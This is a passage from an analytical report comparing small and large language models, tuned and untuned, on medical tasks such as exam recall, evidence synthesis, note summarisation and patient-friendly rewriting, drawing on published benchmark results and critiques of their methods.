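With the two Gemini models' figures, a summary in which 5% of the facts need recall would gain 0.05 × 32.5 + 0.95 × 4.3, or about 6 points. A patient note that explains every diagnosis and drug, with half of its facts recalled from the weights, would gain about 18. These numbers are only illustrative, because the FACTS scores grade whole answers rather than single facts. But size should matter more when the model explains things a document leaves out than when it condenses a document it is given. The medical errors in GPT-4's patient letters are consistent with this, since most were in sentences with added information.

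### What task tuning can and cannot add

Fine-tuning teaches a model the patterns that recur in its training pairs. If a hospital's 2,000 pairs all put the medicines after the reason for admission and stop at 250 words, every pair pushes the weights in the same direction, and the model soon learns the format and length. It can learn what to include in the same way, because the summaries include follow-up appointments and leave out normal blood results. It also learns local abbreviations, such as "TTO" (medicines to take home), which will appear hundreds of times in a British hospital's pairs.

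A new medical fact, such as a side effect of a rare drug, may appear in only one of the 2,000 pairs. Kandpal and colleagues' counts suggest that models learn little from a few mentions. Teaching a model such facts can also lead it to make more things up. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tuned models on facts that were new to them, then tested them on questions they had to answer from memory. According to the summary in *PRISM* (2026), the models made up more as they eventually learned the unfamiliar examples. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) describes the increase as possibly linear.

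Later work has looked at why fine-tuning on new facts can cause errors. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others, while it learned the new facts slowly. Mixing old facts into the tuning data helped only partly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model taught that an invented city, "Bergadena", was in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it the same thing about a place labelled "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, so the damage seems to come from overlap between similar names. Freezing some of the parameters reduced hallucinations and kept the skill that tuning taught.

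Another remedy, which *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies in several forms, is to keep the tuning examples within what the model already knows. This is difficult with hospital data. Most facts in the doctors' summaries that Dua and colleagues checked had no support in the notes, so a model tuned on such pairs practises writing facts that it can neither recall nor copy. That should encourage it to invent facts, but this is an inference, because *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly tested questions answered from memory. Pairs made from a finished discharge letter and a patient note should be safer, provided the note adds little to the letter.

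### Predictions for the four skills

Suppose researchers ran a four-cell comparison with an 8B and a 70B model from the same family and year. The evidence on recall, copying and tuning leads to these predictions:

| Skill | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | The 70B model makes far fewer mistakes in facts it adds, above all on rare conditions, and tuning leaves most of the gap | Tuning closes the gap, or the gap is no wider for rare conditions than for common ones |
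| Argument | The 70B model gives more correct reasons, but a newer 8B model can catch up with an older 70B one | The two sizes do equally well in the same year, or old 70B models stay ahead of new 8B ones |
| Summarisation | The models copy facts from a supplied letter almost equally well, and tuning teaches the 8B model what to include | The tuned 8B model still makes twice as many errors and omissions as the tuned 70B one |
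| Rewriting | The tuned 8B model matches the untuned 70B one on length, layout and plain wording | Readers who don't know which model wrote which note still prefer the 70B model's wording when the facts are the same |

The argument row is the least certain because it rests on Li's finding, from exam questions, that newer models score higher on reasoning than older ones of the same size. The reasons given in a patient letter are often also medical facts, so some of larger models' advantage in recall should carry over to argument. On summarisation, Afzal and colleagues found a near-tie between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which is weak evidence for the prediction.

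A rival view is that larger models are better at language in general, including fluent rewriting and argument. This is consistent with the scaling law, because the lower loss it predicts need not come only from facts. There is also a little direct evidence. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that larger Qwen2.5 models kept closer to a 100-word limit. However, tuning can teach a model to keep to a length limit, so a better test is whether a tuned 70B model beats a tuned 8B one by as much on wording and reasoning as on medical knowledge. If it does, the rival view is right and the division into recall and copying explains little.

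Larger models might also be better at summarisation itself, because choosing what belongs in a summary takes medical knowledge. For example, a slightly raised potassium matters for a patient on spironolactone, a diuretic that can push potassium up, so the summary should include that result. If larger models do have this advantage, their lead should be small for a two-page letter, where a doctor has already chosen what to include, and grow with the length of the record. Given three weeks of raw notes, the 8B model would copy facts correctly but leave out important ones.

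## Models of different sizes given the same instructions

The most direct way to check these predictions is to give several untuned models the same task and the same prompt. This works best when the models come from one family and one release, because their maker will have trained them on similar text with similar methods, so size is the main difference. Google's Gemma 3 models of March 2025, at 4B and 27B, come close to meeting this condition. Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model gives much weaker evidence about size, since the two also differ in training text, age and writing style.

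### Recalling facts and reading documents

Google used the two Gemma 3 models as a baseline for its medically adapted MedGemma models, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) give the scores. Two of the tests are exams that the model answers from memory. MedQA has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA has 4,183 questions from Indian entrance exams. In the other tests, the model works from a text. PubMedQA has questions about what a research abstract shows, EHRNoteQA has questions about a patient's notes, and in the laboratory tests the model extracts results from lab reports.

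| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (from memory) | 50.7 | 74.9 | 24.2 | 49% |
| MedMCQA (from memory) | 45.4 | 62.6 | 17.2 | 32% |
| PubMedQA (from an abstract) | 68.4 | 73.4 | 5.0 | 16% |
| EHRNoteQA (from patient notes) | 78.0 | 90.3 | 12.3 | 56% |
| Lab reports (mean F1 of three sets) | 62.0 | 73.0 | 11.0 | 29% |

Measured in points, the larger model gains most on the exams, where it has to recall facts, and less on tasks that provide the text, which fits the theory.

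The last column complicates this. On the patient notes the 27B model makes fewer than half as many errors as the 4B one, a bigger proportional improvement than on either exam. A hospital that worries about how many letters go out with a mistake in them should probably care more about that column than about points. So the prediction that small and large models read a document almost equally well looks too generous to a 4B model of this generation. (The prediction was about 8B and 70B models, and part of the 4B model's trouble may be that it sits near the minimum size for careful reading.)

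The small gain on PubMedQA is also somewhat suspect. The test has 500 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and even Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's strongest models, reaches only 82.2%, which leaves little room for any model to pull ahead. But the pattern is nearly the same in a second family, OpenBioLLM, a medically adapted Llama. From the 8B version to the 70B, the scores its developers report rise by 19.2 points on MedQA, 17.1 on MedMCQA and 4.9 on PubMedQA.

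### When the larger model has also had more training

The two MedGemma models seem to allow an equally clean comparison of size. On MedQA, the 4B version scored 64.4% and the 27B version 87.7%. That 23.3-point gap is almost the same as the gap between the base models.

The two scores were not obtained in the same way, though. Google marks the 27B figure "with test-time scaling", meaning the model used extra computation on each answer, but the 4B figure has no such mark. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* lists a 27B model at 85.3%. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists two 27B versions, a text-only one and a multimodal one that also reads images. The 85.3% probably belongs to the multimodal version, because the same column includes X-ray scores. With that figure, the gap is 20.9 points.

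Google had also trained both sizes on 9,275 practice questions from MedQA. For this one test, that is close to task tuning, although it doesn't teach the models to write letters.

Differences in training data can badly distort a size comparison, as they did on EHRQA, a test that asks questions about the electronic records of software-generated patients. MedGemma 4B scored 67.6% and MedGemma 27B scored 90.5%, a gap as large as the one on the licensing exam. Google had trained the 27B model, but not the 4B model, on EHRQA's training questions. When it trained the next 4B version, MedGemma 1.5, on 9,809 of them, the score rose to 89.6%. Nearly all of the 23-point gap came from the training data, and size accounts for about one point.

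Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model from Alibaba, got 87.3% on the same questions. Finding a fact in a tidy record evidently doesn't take many parameters. Real hospital records are much messier, and 4B models still do worse than larger ones on them, at least in the Gemma family.

### Size against age

Google has kept releasing small medical models, so their MedQA scores allow a rough comparison between the effects of model size and release date. The score for the newest, the small version of MedGemma 2, comes from *MedGemma 2* (2026), an article in the Spanish health newspaper Redacción Médica.

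| Model | Parameters | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 4B | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 4B (2025) | 4B | 64.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (2026) | 4B | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 4B | 76.8% |
| MedGemma 2 E4B (December 2026) | 4.5B effective | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 27B | 74.9% |
| MedGemma 27B, multimodal (2025) | 27B | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 95.1% |

Google's small medical model gained 17.9 points on the exam between May 2025 and December 2026. The 27B model from 2025, nearly seven times as large, scored 20.9 points higher than the small model from that year, so the new small model is within three points of it. The untuned Qwen model scored higher than the older Gemma 3 27B on the exam and about the same on the patient notes, with 90.6% against 90.3%.

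The comparison slightly overstates progress over time, because the new small model isn't strictly the same size as the old one. It has about 8B parameters in total, like the Gemma 4 model it is built on, according to Toolome's *MedGemma 2*, an entry in a directory of biology software. It may also have used step-by-step reasoning. Faisal notes that Google turned this on when it tested the larger MedGemma 2 on a benchmark of clinical tool use, and if Google did the same for MedQA, part of the gain comes from the added reasoning.

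Li found no sign that newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. If MedQA measured only recall, small models shouldn't have improved this much on it, so it probably measures several things. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. This tests reasoning from common medical facts, and reasoning has improved among models of the same size. Training on exam questions also helps. Some of the test questions may also have been in the training text, a possibility Google raises in the *MedGemma Technical Report* when it notes that newer models tend to do better on older public tests.

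Results on a harder exam support this reading. Google kept MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 expert-level text questions, out of MedGemma's training. Each question has ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. MedGemma 4B scored 14.2%, MedGemma 1.5 4B 16.4% and Qwen3 VL 4B 17.5%. The 27B model, which got 85.3% on MedQA, scored 21.8%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 78.2%.

None of the open models comes close to the proprietary ones here, and that gap is far larger than the one between 4B and 27B. The sizes of the Gemini models are undisclosed, so parameters, training and longer reasoning could each account for much of their lead. My guess is that a new small model can replace an older, larger one for patient letters when the diagnosis is common, but I don't expect it to when the letter has to explain an unusual disease.

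Some of the progress in small models also comes from improvements in large ones. Google trained the MedGemma models partly on the answers of a much larger "teacher" model, including its answers to about 200,000 questions that the teacher had made up, and used an improved teacher for version 1.5.

### Argument: reaching the conclusion of a systematic review

Exam questions have one right answer that follows from the facts, while medical argument more often requires weighing conflicting evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test of this skill.

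Three annotators turned the conclusions of 100 reviews into 284 questions. The reviews came from Cochrane, an international non-profit whose volunteers collect all the trials on a medical question and judge what they show together. Every question has the form "Is this outcome higher, lower or the same with treatment A compared with treatment B?", and the five permitted answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, as full texts where these are free to reuse and otherwise as abstracts, and must give a rationale before its answer. The annotators kept a question only if at least three quarters of the evidence behind the review's conclusion, by statistical weight, came from studies whose supplied text contained the necessary numbers.

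Polzak and colleagues ran 24 models, from 7B to 671B parameters, with the same short prompt. DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671B parameters, scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Both scores have a margin of about plus or minus 6 points, so they don't show which of the two models is better. There were 53 questions, out of 284, that no model answered correctly.

One of those 53 concerned whether the infection rate in schools during the Covid pandemic was higher, lower or the same when pupils and staff who had met an infected person took daily tests instead of isolating for ten days. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the statistical interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full text of the study and answered "no difference". It repeated the study's own finding accurately enough but didn't question it, and that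 finding was about infections with symptoms, whereas the question was about all infections.

Across all the models, accuracy was highest where the reviewers had rated the evidence as strong and lowest where the right answer was "uncertain effect", which the models seldom chose. This is worrying for patient letters, where doctors sometimes have to admit they don't know why a fever came back.

Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when all the source studies agreed with the review and 41.2% of the time when none did. I'd discount the first number somewhat, because the researchers judged whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. The questions with full agreement are therefore ones that DeepSeek V3 finds easy.

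Within a model family, performance improved greatly from about 7B to 70B parameters but little beyond that. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the scaling law.

However, the evidence for the plateau comes from few comparisons. Llama 3.1 is the only family in the study with ordinary dense models both at 70B and well above it, at 405B. Llama 4 comes as 109B and 400B, but both are mixture-of-experts models with 17B active parameters. With margins of 6 points, a real gain of 3 or 4 points from a larger model would not show up in the results. All 24 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and today's frontier models may well do better.

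Some of the rise in scores below 70B comes from models following the answer format more often. The scoring program accepted only answers that exactly matched one of the five options. Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each gave such an answer less than 60% of the time, so neither could score above 60% however well it reasoned. Across all models, an average of 58.1% of the answers in the right format were correct. An 8B model with that accuracy and 60% valid answers would score about 35%. On those figures, format errors alone could lower its score by more than 20 points, which is a large part of any lead a 70B model might have.

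Most models also did worse as the studies got longer, except the group above 100B parameters. This gives some support to the idea that a larger model's lead grows with the length of the record. But the 70B group fell below 50% accuracy at around 11,000 to 15,000 tokens, while the 32B group stayed above 50% even on the longest inputs. Polzak and colleagues attribute the 70B group's drop mainly to its medically adapted models. Several of those can take in only 8,000 or 16,000 tokens at a time, so they had to read long papers in pieces and revise their answer after each piece.

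The medically adapted HuatuoGPT-o1 70B scored 24.8 points higher with abstracts than with full papers, even though abstracts contain less information. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points higher with full papers. For a hospital with a weaker model, shortening the input could help more than changing the model.

### Summarising hospital notes

If size helps most with recall and argument, models of different sizes should differ least when summarising a supplied note. Naemi and Sahafi (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization*, tested this by having 16 models each summarise the same 30,000 notes from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. The notes averaged 1,602 words.

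One prompt asked for an "abstractive" summary, written in the model's own words. The summary was to be a 200-word paragraph followed by lists of the patient's diseases, family background, medicines on admission and at discharge, and discharge instructions. In four of the study's model families, a smaller and a larger model ran on the same local machine.

| Smaller and larger model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore F1 | Seconds per note |
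|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.435 and 0.355 | 0.814 and 0.821 | 5 and 691 |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 0.414 and 0.402 | 0.830 and 0.835 | 14 and 22 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 0.311 and 0.373 | 0.827 and 0.835 | 16 and 37 |
| Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B | 0.428 and 0.413 | 0.813 and 0.828 | 8 and 389 |

The smaller model scores higher on word overlap in three of the four pairs, and Llama 3 8B has the highest ROUGE-1 of all 16 models. The larger model scores higher on similarity of meaning in all four pairs, by 0.005 to 0.015. With 30,000 notes, these differences in meaning scores are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are tiny, and all 16 models score between 0.801 and 0.837 on this measure.

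Naemi and Sahafi conclude that models of 8B and 9B often come close to much larger ones with a fraction of the computing resources. The 70B Llama took about 126 times as long per note as the 8B one, probably because it didn't fit in the graphics card's 40 gigabytes of memory. On a rented cloud machine the same model needed 23 seconds, so a hospital with better equipment would avoid that slowdown.

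The evidence on quality is weaker than it looks. Clinicians helped write the prompts, but none rated the summaries. All the scores compare a summary with a reference, and the paper doesn't say who wrote the references, though it mentions that no large set of clinician-annotated summaries exists. If another language model wrote the references, the scores measure similarity to that model's summaries. The tables also contain slips. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.810 doesn't fit its precision of 0.873 and recall of 0.803, which would give about 0.837 and move it from near the bottom to a tie for first place.

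A wrong dose barely changes scores of this kind, so the averages would look much as they do here even if an 8B model made that mistake ten times as often as a 70B model.

The study's other prompt asked for an "extractive" summary, which stays close to the note's wording and copies lists word for word. With this prompt, the larger model in all four pairs had the higher ROUGE-1, by 0.002 (Qwen3) to 0.061 (Gemma 3). Larger models seem slightly better at copying faithfully when asked, though the wording of the free summaries shows no such trend.

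Checking the facts in a summary one by one is a better test. Afzal and colleagues did this with six models on four tasks, using their joint check. The tasks included summarising 1,000 research articles and answering 1,130 questions from biomedical experts, once with passages the experts had chosen and once from memory. Two pairs of models, one Llama and one Mistral, allow a comparison by size, though the Mistral pair is less closely matched because Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model.

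| Share of facts judged correct | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an article | 86.3% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 86.2% |
| Lay summary of an article | 91.5% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Answer from supplied passages | 76.1% | 75.1% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Answer from memory | 32.1% | 45.9% | 31.9% | 36.5% |

When the models have a text to work from, the larger ones score between 2.4 points lower and 4.9 points higher than the smaller ones. When they answer from memory, the 70B Llama scores 13.8 points higher than the smaller Llama. This is the pattern expected if size helps more with recalling than with copying, and it comes from free writing, not multiple-choice questions.

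The bottom row is the least trustworthy, though, because the joint check scores answers from memory far too low. A simpler check against Wikipedia alone came closer to the medically trained raters' judgements on this task, and it reverses the result, with 71.3% for the 8B Llama and 34.8% for the 70B. Given every other test of recall, the smaller model is very unlikely to know twice as much medicine. But because the gap changes direction with the checking method, it is weak evidence either way, and the evidence that size helps recall has to come from the exam scores and the work with obscure facts.

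The three rows above it are steadier. Like the MIMIC-IV results, they show little difference by size, and they come from a method that assesses facts. Scores differ more between model families than between sizes. Gemma 2 9B scored 71.0% on ordinary summaries, lower than both smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Rewriting for people without medical training

The lay summaries in the same study are the closest thing here to a test of rewriting. Each model turned a biology or medical article of about 6,700 words into a short text for the general public. Model size made almost no difference, and all six models wrote more accurate lay summaries than technical ones. Afzal and colleagues suggest that simple wording leaves less opportunity to confuse technical terms.

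The choice of model family mattered far more than size. Mistral 7B got 94.9% of the facts right, while the larger Gemma 2 9B got 76.4%. Comparing only these two would suggest that adding parameters lowers accuracy.

Nobody tested whether lay readers could follow the texts. A summary that keeps "myocardial infarction" and all the statistics can score 100% for accuracy and still be useless to the person it is for. A model can easily be accurate by staying close to the original wording, which is what rewriting has to avoid. So the near-tie shows that an 8B model can put an article into other words without adding many errors. Finding out which of the two models writes better for patients would require testing the texts with readers, because accuracy checks can't measure that.

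### The same prompt doesn't suit every model

Rewriting also depends on following instructions, such as writing at a given reading level, keeping to a page or putting the medicines in a table. Small models are worse at this, judging by how often the 8B Llamas missed the answer format in MedEvidence. Google saw something similar when it had models act as a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The 27B MedGemma did better than human physicians on one version of the exercise, but the 4B models, adapted or not, had trouble following the instructions for taking part.

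Larger models can also fail to give valid answers. In MedEvidence, both Llama 4 models (109B and 400B total parameters) gave valid answers less than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B always did. A hospital may be able to prevent invalid answers from small models by tuning them on the task.

When every model gets the same prompt, the choice of prompt can decide how they rank. Polzak and colleagues also tested a longer prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and population, and grade its evidence before answering. The five models that had done worst with the short prompt, four of them 7B or 8B models, improved. DeepSeek V3 had done best with the short prompt, but its performance fell by nearly 20%. The advantage of large models was therefore much smaller with the long prompt.

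In the MedGemma studies, Google's researchers tuned the prompts by hand for MedGemma 1.5 on separate practice questions, and found that changes to a prompt sometimes had a large effect on the score. They don't describe doing the same for the Qwen model, so its scores may understate its ability. This weakens the case for Google's own models in the comparison and makes the Qwen model's tie with Gemma 3 27B on patient notes more impressive.

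A hospital can adapt its prompt to the model it uses, reading some of the letters the model produces and changing the wording until they improve. A small model that needs three careful paragraphs of instructions costs no more to run than a large one that needs a single line. A fairer test would give a clinician the same number of hours to adjust each model's prompt. The hospital can also train a small model on finished examples, which changes the comparison more than any prompt.

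## Tuned small models against untuned large ones

Training a small model on finished examples changes its output far more than rewording its prompt. In 2023 that was enough to beat the largest model in the comparison. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, every tuned model, down to one with 220 million parameters, scored higher on all three tasks than the prompted GPT-3. The lead varied enormously from task to task:

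| Task | Best tuned 345M model | GPT-3, 175B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement follows from a note (accuracy) | 90.0% | 80.5% |
| Find the answer in a radiology report (F1) | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Label follow-up instructions in a discharge summary (F1) | 80.5% | 15.4% |

The 15.4% is a poor guide to how well GPT-3 reads discharge summaries. The dataset's creators split the summaries into sentences mechanically, so a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" is often treated as a sentence. If the sentence below it contained follow-up information, they gave the heading the same label. The rule can't be guessed from the label names, but a model trained on labelled summaries soon learns it. Tuned models beat GPT-3 on this task after training on only five summaries.

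The small models needed more training examples for the radiology questions. GatorTron, a 345M model trained mostly on notes from a Florida hospital system, scored below GPT-3 when tuned on 49 question-and-answer pairs, and above it when tuned on about 250. GatorTron also scored 10 points lower on US medical licensing questions than PubMedGPT, a 2.7B model trained on research articles. But it did better on the radiology reports, with 75.9% against 69.8%, so knowing medicine and reading hospital notes are evidently different abilities.

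### Treatment plans, codes and labels

Large models follow instructions much better now than GPT-3 did, so newer experiments are a harder test for tuned small models. *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Large Language Models to Improve Their Performance* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the biggest gains from tuning. The study collected 7,903 cases from the radiation oncology department of the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, used about 7,500 to tune two 7B models with LoRA, and kept about 400 for testing. Given a short diagnosis, the models had to write the treatment plan, choose the type of radiation, or assign the diagnosis code that hospitals use for records and billing.

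| Task | Llama 2 7B, untuned and tuned | Mistral 7B, untuned and tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan (ROUGE-1) | 0.075 and 0.531 | 0.058 and 0.545 |
| Type of radiation (accuracy) | 49.9% and 70.5% | 36.7% and 72.2% |
| Diagnosis code (accuracy) | 18.0% and 64.2% | 8.2% and 73.7% |

Each figure is the best from ten settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

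In one test case, the clinic's plan for a patient with a small breast tumour was a single line of shorthand prescribing 25 Gy (a unit of radiation dose) in five sessions, with photons. The tuned Llama wrote the same dose in the same shorthand, but added chemotherapy, which the clinic's line didn't mention. The untuned Llama wrote a numbered essay suggesting 40 to 50 Gy in 10 to 14 sessions. Some of the jump in ROUGE therefore comes from learning the clinic's writing style, but the tuned model also matched the clinic's dose.

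Two residents graded the tuned models' plans and found 64% (Llama) and 66% (Mistral) acceptable. They didn't grade the untuned models' plans because the output was too messy. About 64% of the patients had photon treatment, so always answering "photon" for the type of radiation would be right about 64% of the time. The tuned models beat that by only 6 to 8 points at their best temperature, and by 4 to 5 points at the median one.

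Wang and colleagues mention in one sentence that the tuned Llama 2 7B also outperformed an untuned Llama 3.1 70B. They give no scores and leave the comparison to later work. They properly test the small model both with and without tuning, but their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for three of the four combinations of model size and tuning. The researchers tuned models of 1B to 1.7B parameters on 5,506 examples from six Italian medical datasets, which took about two hours per model on one graphics card. They compared these with Qwen3-32B, which had four solved examples in its prompt. The table also shows the untuned Qwen3-1.7B with four examples, so that all three columns come from one model family. Scores run from 0 to 100.

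| Task | 1.7B, four examples | 1.7B, tuned | 32B, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding medical terms in a text | 20.6 | 62.6 | 49.7 |
| Filling in trial forms from notes | 37.0 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Linking tests to their results | 12.3 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| Marking the parts of an argument | 54.5 | 82.0 | 66.3 |
| Answering exam questions | 44.4 | 64.0 | 82.8 |
| Mean | 33.8 | 63.9 | 54.7 |

The tuned 1.7B model leads by 9.2 points on average. By the equation for the four-cell comparison, that lead is the 30.1 points gained from tuning the small model minus the larger model's 20.9-point advantage without tuning. Size mattered a great deal here, but tuning mattered more. Nobody tuned the 32B model, which might have beaten all the others if tuned.

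Tuning must have taught the small model more than the strict answer format that the scoring program required. Ferrazzi and colleagues ran the untuned models with constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token that would break the format. With both this constraint and the four examples, the untuned 1.7B model reached 36.8. The remaining 27 points most likely came from the annotators' habits, which the training examples also contained. The scoring program gave credit only for exact matches, so a model that marked "severe chest pain" where the annotators had marked "chest pain" got nothing.

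On exam questions, by contrast, the untuned 32B model beat the tuned 1.7B model by a wide margin. The training set had only 434 exam questions, too few to teach a 1.7B model the medicine that a 32B model has already learned.

The tuned model's lead also disappeared on other data. On six datasets that Ferrazzi and colleagues kept out of training, the 32B model scored 61.7 and the tuned 1.7B model 39.3. Three of the six were exam questions, where the large model would win anyway. The other three required models to identify medical terms, as the training data did, but came from different notes or followed different definitions. The tuned model still beat its untuned version there by 6.1 points.

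The model scored 82.0 on the argument task, which required it to find the claims and premises in someone else's text. This shows that it can recognise a doctor's argument, which is much easier than making one.

### Condensing a patient's question

People who write to medical websites tend to include far more than a doctor needs. *FocusMed* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers the task of turning each of these messages, which average about 66 words, into a single question of about 11 words that a doctor can answer quickly. This is closer to a mixed medical task than labelling is, because the model has to pick out what matters and reword it for a different reader. The researchers tuned two small models with QLoRA on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 100 questions.

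| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.358 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.364 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.379 | 0.160 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 0.357 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.366 | 0.158 |

The small models matched GPT-4o even without tuning. Tuning raised Llama's ROUGE-1 by 0.015, which is too small to mean much on 100 questions. The ROUGE-2 scores rose more, as would happen if the models had mainly learned how the reference writers phrase a question.

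Serious mistakes also remained after tuning. One patient wanted to know whether methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, was connected to certain symptoms. The tuned Qwen model left out the drug's name and wrote a question about side effects in general. In another case, "13 days" became "prolonged", although the duration could affect the diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues therefore added two steps. A model first extracts the main drugs and symptoms from the message, and the tuned model uses that list to write its question. Four combinations of models each produce a version, and a scoring program picks the best. Together the steps raised ROUGE-L from 0.339 to 0.386, a much larger gain than tuning alone had produced. Two small models write the questions in the winning system, but the scoring program relies on DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model, to break every version into single facts and check them against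 the patient's message.

The same system scored much higher on a second collection of questions, MeQSum, with a ROUGE-L of 0.589 after training on only 400 pairs. Both tests used training pairs from MeQSum, but the questions in the other test came from elsewhere. BART, an older and much smaller summarisation model, shows a similar gap, scoring 0.502 on MeQSum and 0.293 on the other test. The other test may be harder, but scores would also be lower if the people who wrote its reference summaries had different habits.

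Tuning gave mixed results on longer answers. In *IMB* (2025), a benchmark of Italian medical questions, tuning Llama 3.2 1B on open-ended answers raised its ROUGE-1 from 0.232 to 0.286 and its BERTScore F1 from 0.642 to 0.698, but lowered its METEOR, a word-matching score that gives extra weight to recall, from 0.214 to 0.168. This may be because the tuned model wrote shorter answers, which matched the references better but covered less of them.

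### Whole notes and discharge summaries

Tuning a small model on a large set of examples can bring almost no improvement when the documents are a page or longer. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* describes tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on 20,357 hospital admissions, nearly three times as many cases as the cancer clinic had. Each run took almost four days. Mistral's ROUGE-1 rose from 21.6% to 22.3%, and Llama's fell from 14.2% to 14.0%.

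Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 23.3% without any training on the task and 30.9% when the researchers put one finished summary in its prompt. That gain was ten times as large as Mistral's from tuning on 20,357 examples. GPT-4 rose only from 21.0% to 22.3% with its example, which is level with the tuned Mistral.

The prompt for the company models listed the sections that a discharge summary should have, while the 7B models got one sentence of instructions because of memory limits. The researchers suspect that the shorter prompt hurt the small models' results. No model did well when a clinician rated summaries of three admissions from 1 to 5, but tuning helped somewhat. The untuned Mistral got mostly 1s and the tuned one mostly 2s, while GPT-4 with one example got 3 for everything.

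A deeper problem is that the finished summaries averaged 1,803 words and their source notes only 1,553, so the summaries can't be just condensed versions of the notes. Dua and colleagues also found that doctors add a great deal that the notes don't contain. The Porto results are worst for the sections that doctors usually write on the last day, such as the medicines to take home. More training pairs can't teach a model what a doctor decided about a patient if the notes don't record it.

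Notes of short conversations between doctor and patient avoid most of that problem, because nearly everything in the note comes from the conversation. In *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Ahmed and Sadeque (2026) tuned four models on 1,201 pairs of conversations and notes, using one modest graphics card on a public website. The conversations were about 142 words long and the notes about 48. A physician then rated the notes from 1 to 5.

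| Tuned model | ROUGE-1 | Physician's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.369 | 4.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.389 | 4.71 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.456 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.457 | 4.72 |

This experiment tested only tuned models, the largest with 8B parameters, so it can't show how a tuned small model compares with a very large one. The 8B Llama beat the 3B one on both measures, which suggests that size still matters after tuning, at least among small models. Mistral ranks much higher in the physician's ratings than on ROUGE, another sign that word overlap is a rough guide to quality.

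Ahmed and Sadeque also tried to expand their training data by translating the pairs into French and Spanish and back into English, which tripled the number of pairs. The 8B Llama's score fell from 0.457 to 0.413, and Mistral got worse too. The translated pairs reworded the same medical situations without adding new ones, and the varied wording probably made it harder for the model to learn the intended phrasing.

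The tuned models also usually wrote "he" when a conversation gave no clue to the patient's sex, and more careful prompting didn't fix this. The reference notes state the sex even where the conversation doesn't, so a model tuned on them learns to guess.

### Training a small model to argue

*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6B to 8B parameters. The models have to explain their answers to psychiatric questions as well as choose them, which comes closer to making a case of their own than marking up arguments or shortening questions does.

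The models first went through ordinary task tuning on 7,112 questions with answers, then reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and a program rewards the better ones. The program was a second model that Lin and colleagues had trained on 18,569 question-and-answer pairs from psychiatric research articles. It gives 0 or 2 points each for the cause of the illness, the symptoms, the test results, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment, then adds or subtracts one point for clarity and one for organisation. If three answers score 12, 6 and 6, their mean is 8, so the update makes the 12-point answer more likely and the other two less likely.

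On a test of 1,737 questions, reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's score from 24.8% to 30.4% and the 8B model's from 28.3% to 32.4%, while 300 medical students averaged 30.9%. Ordinary tuning accounts for roughly half to two thirds of those gains. The gap between the two models shrank from 3.5 points to 2.0, so training made up for some of the difference in size.

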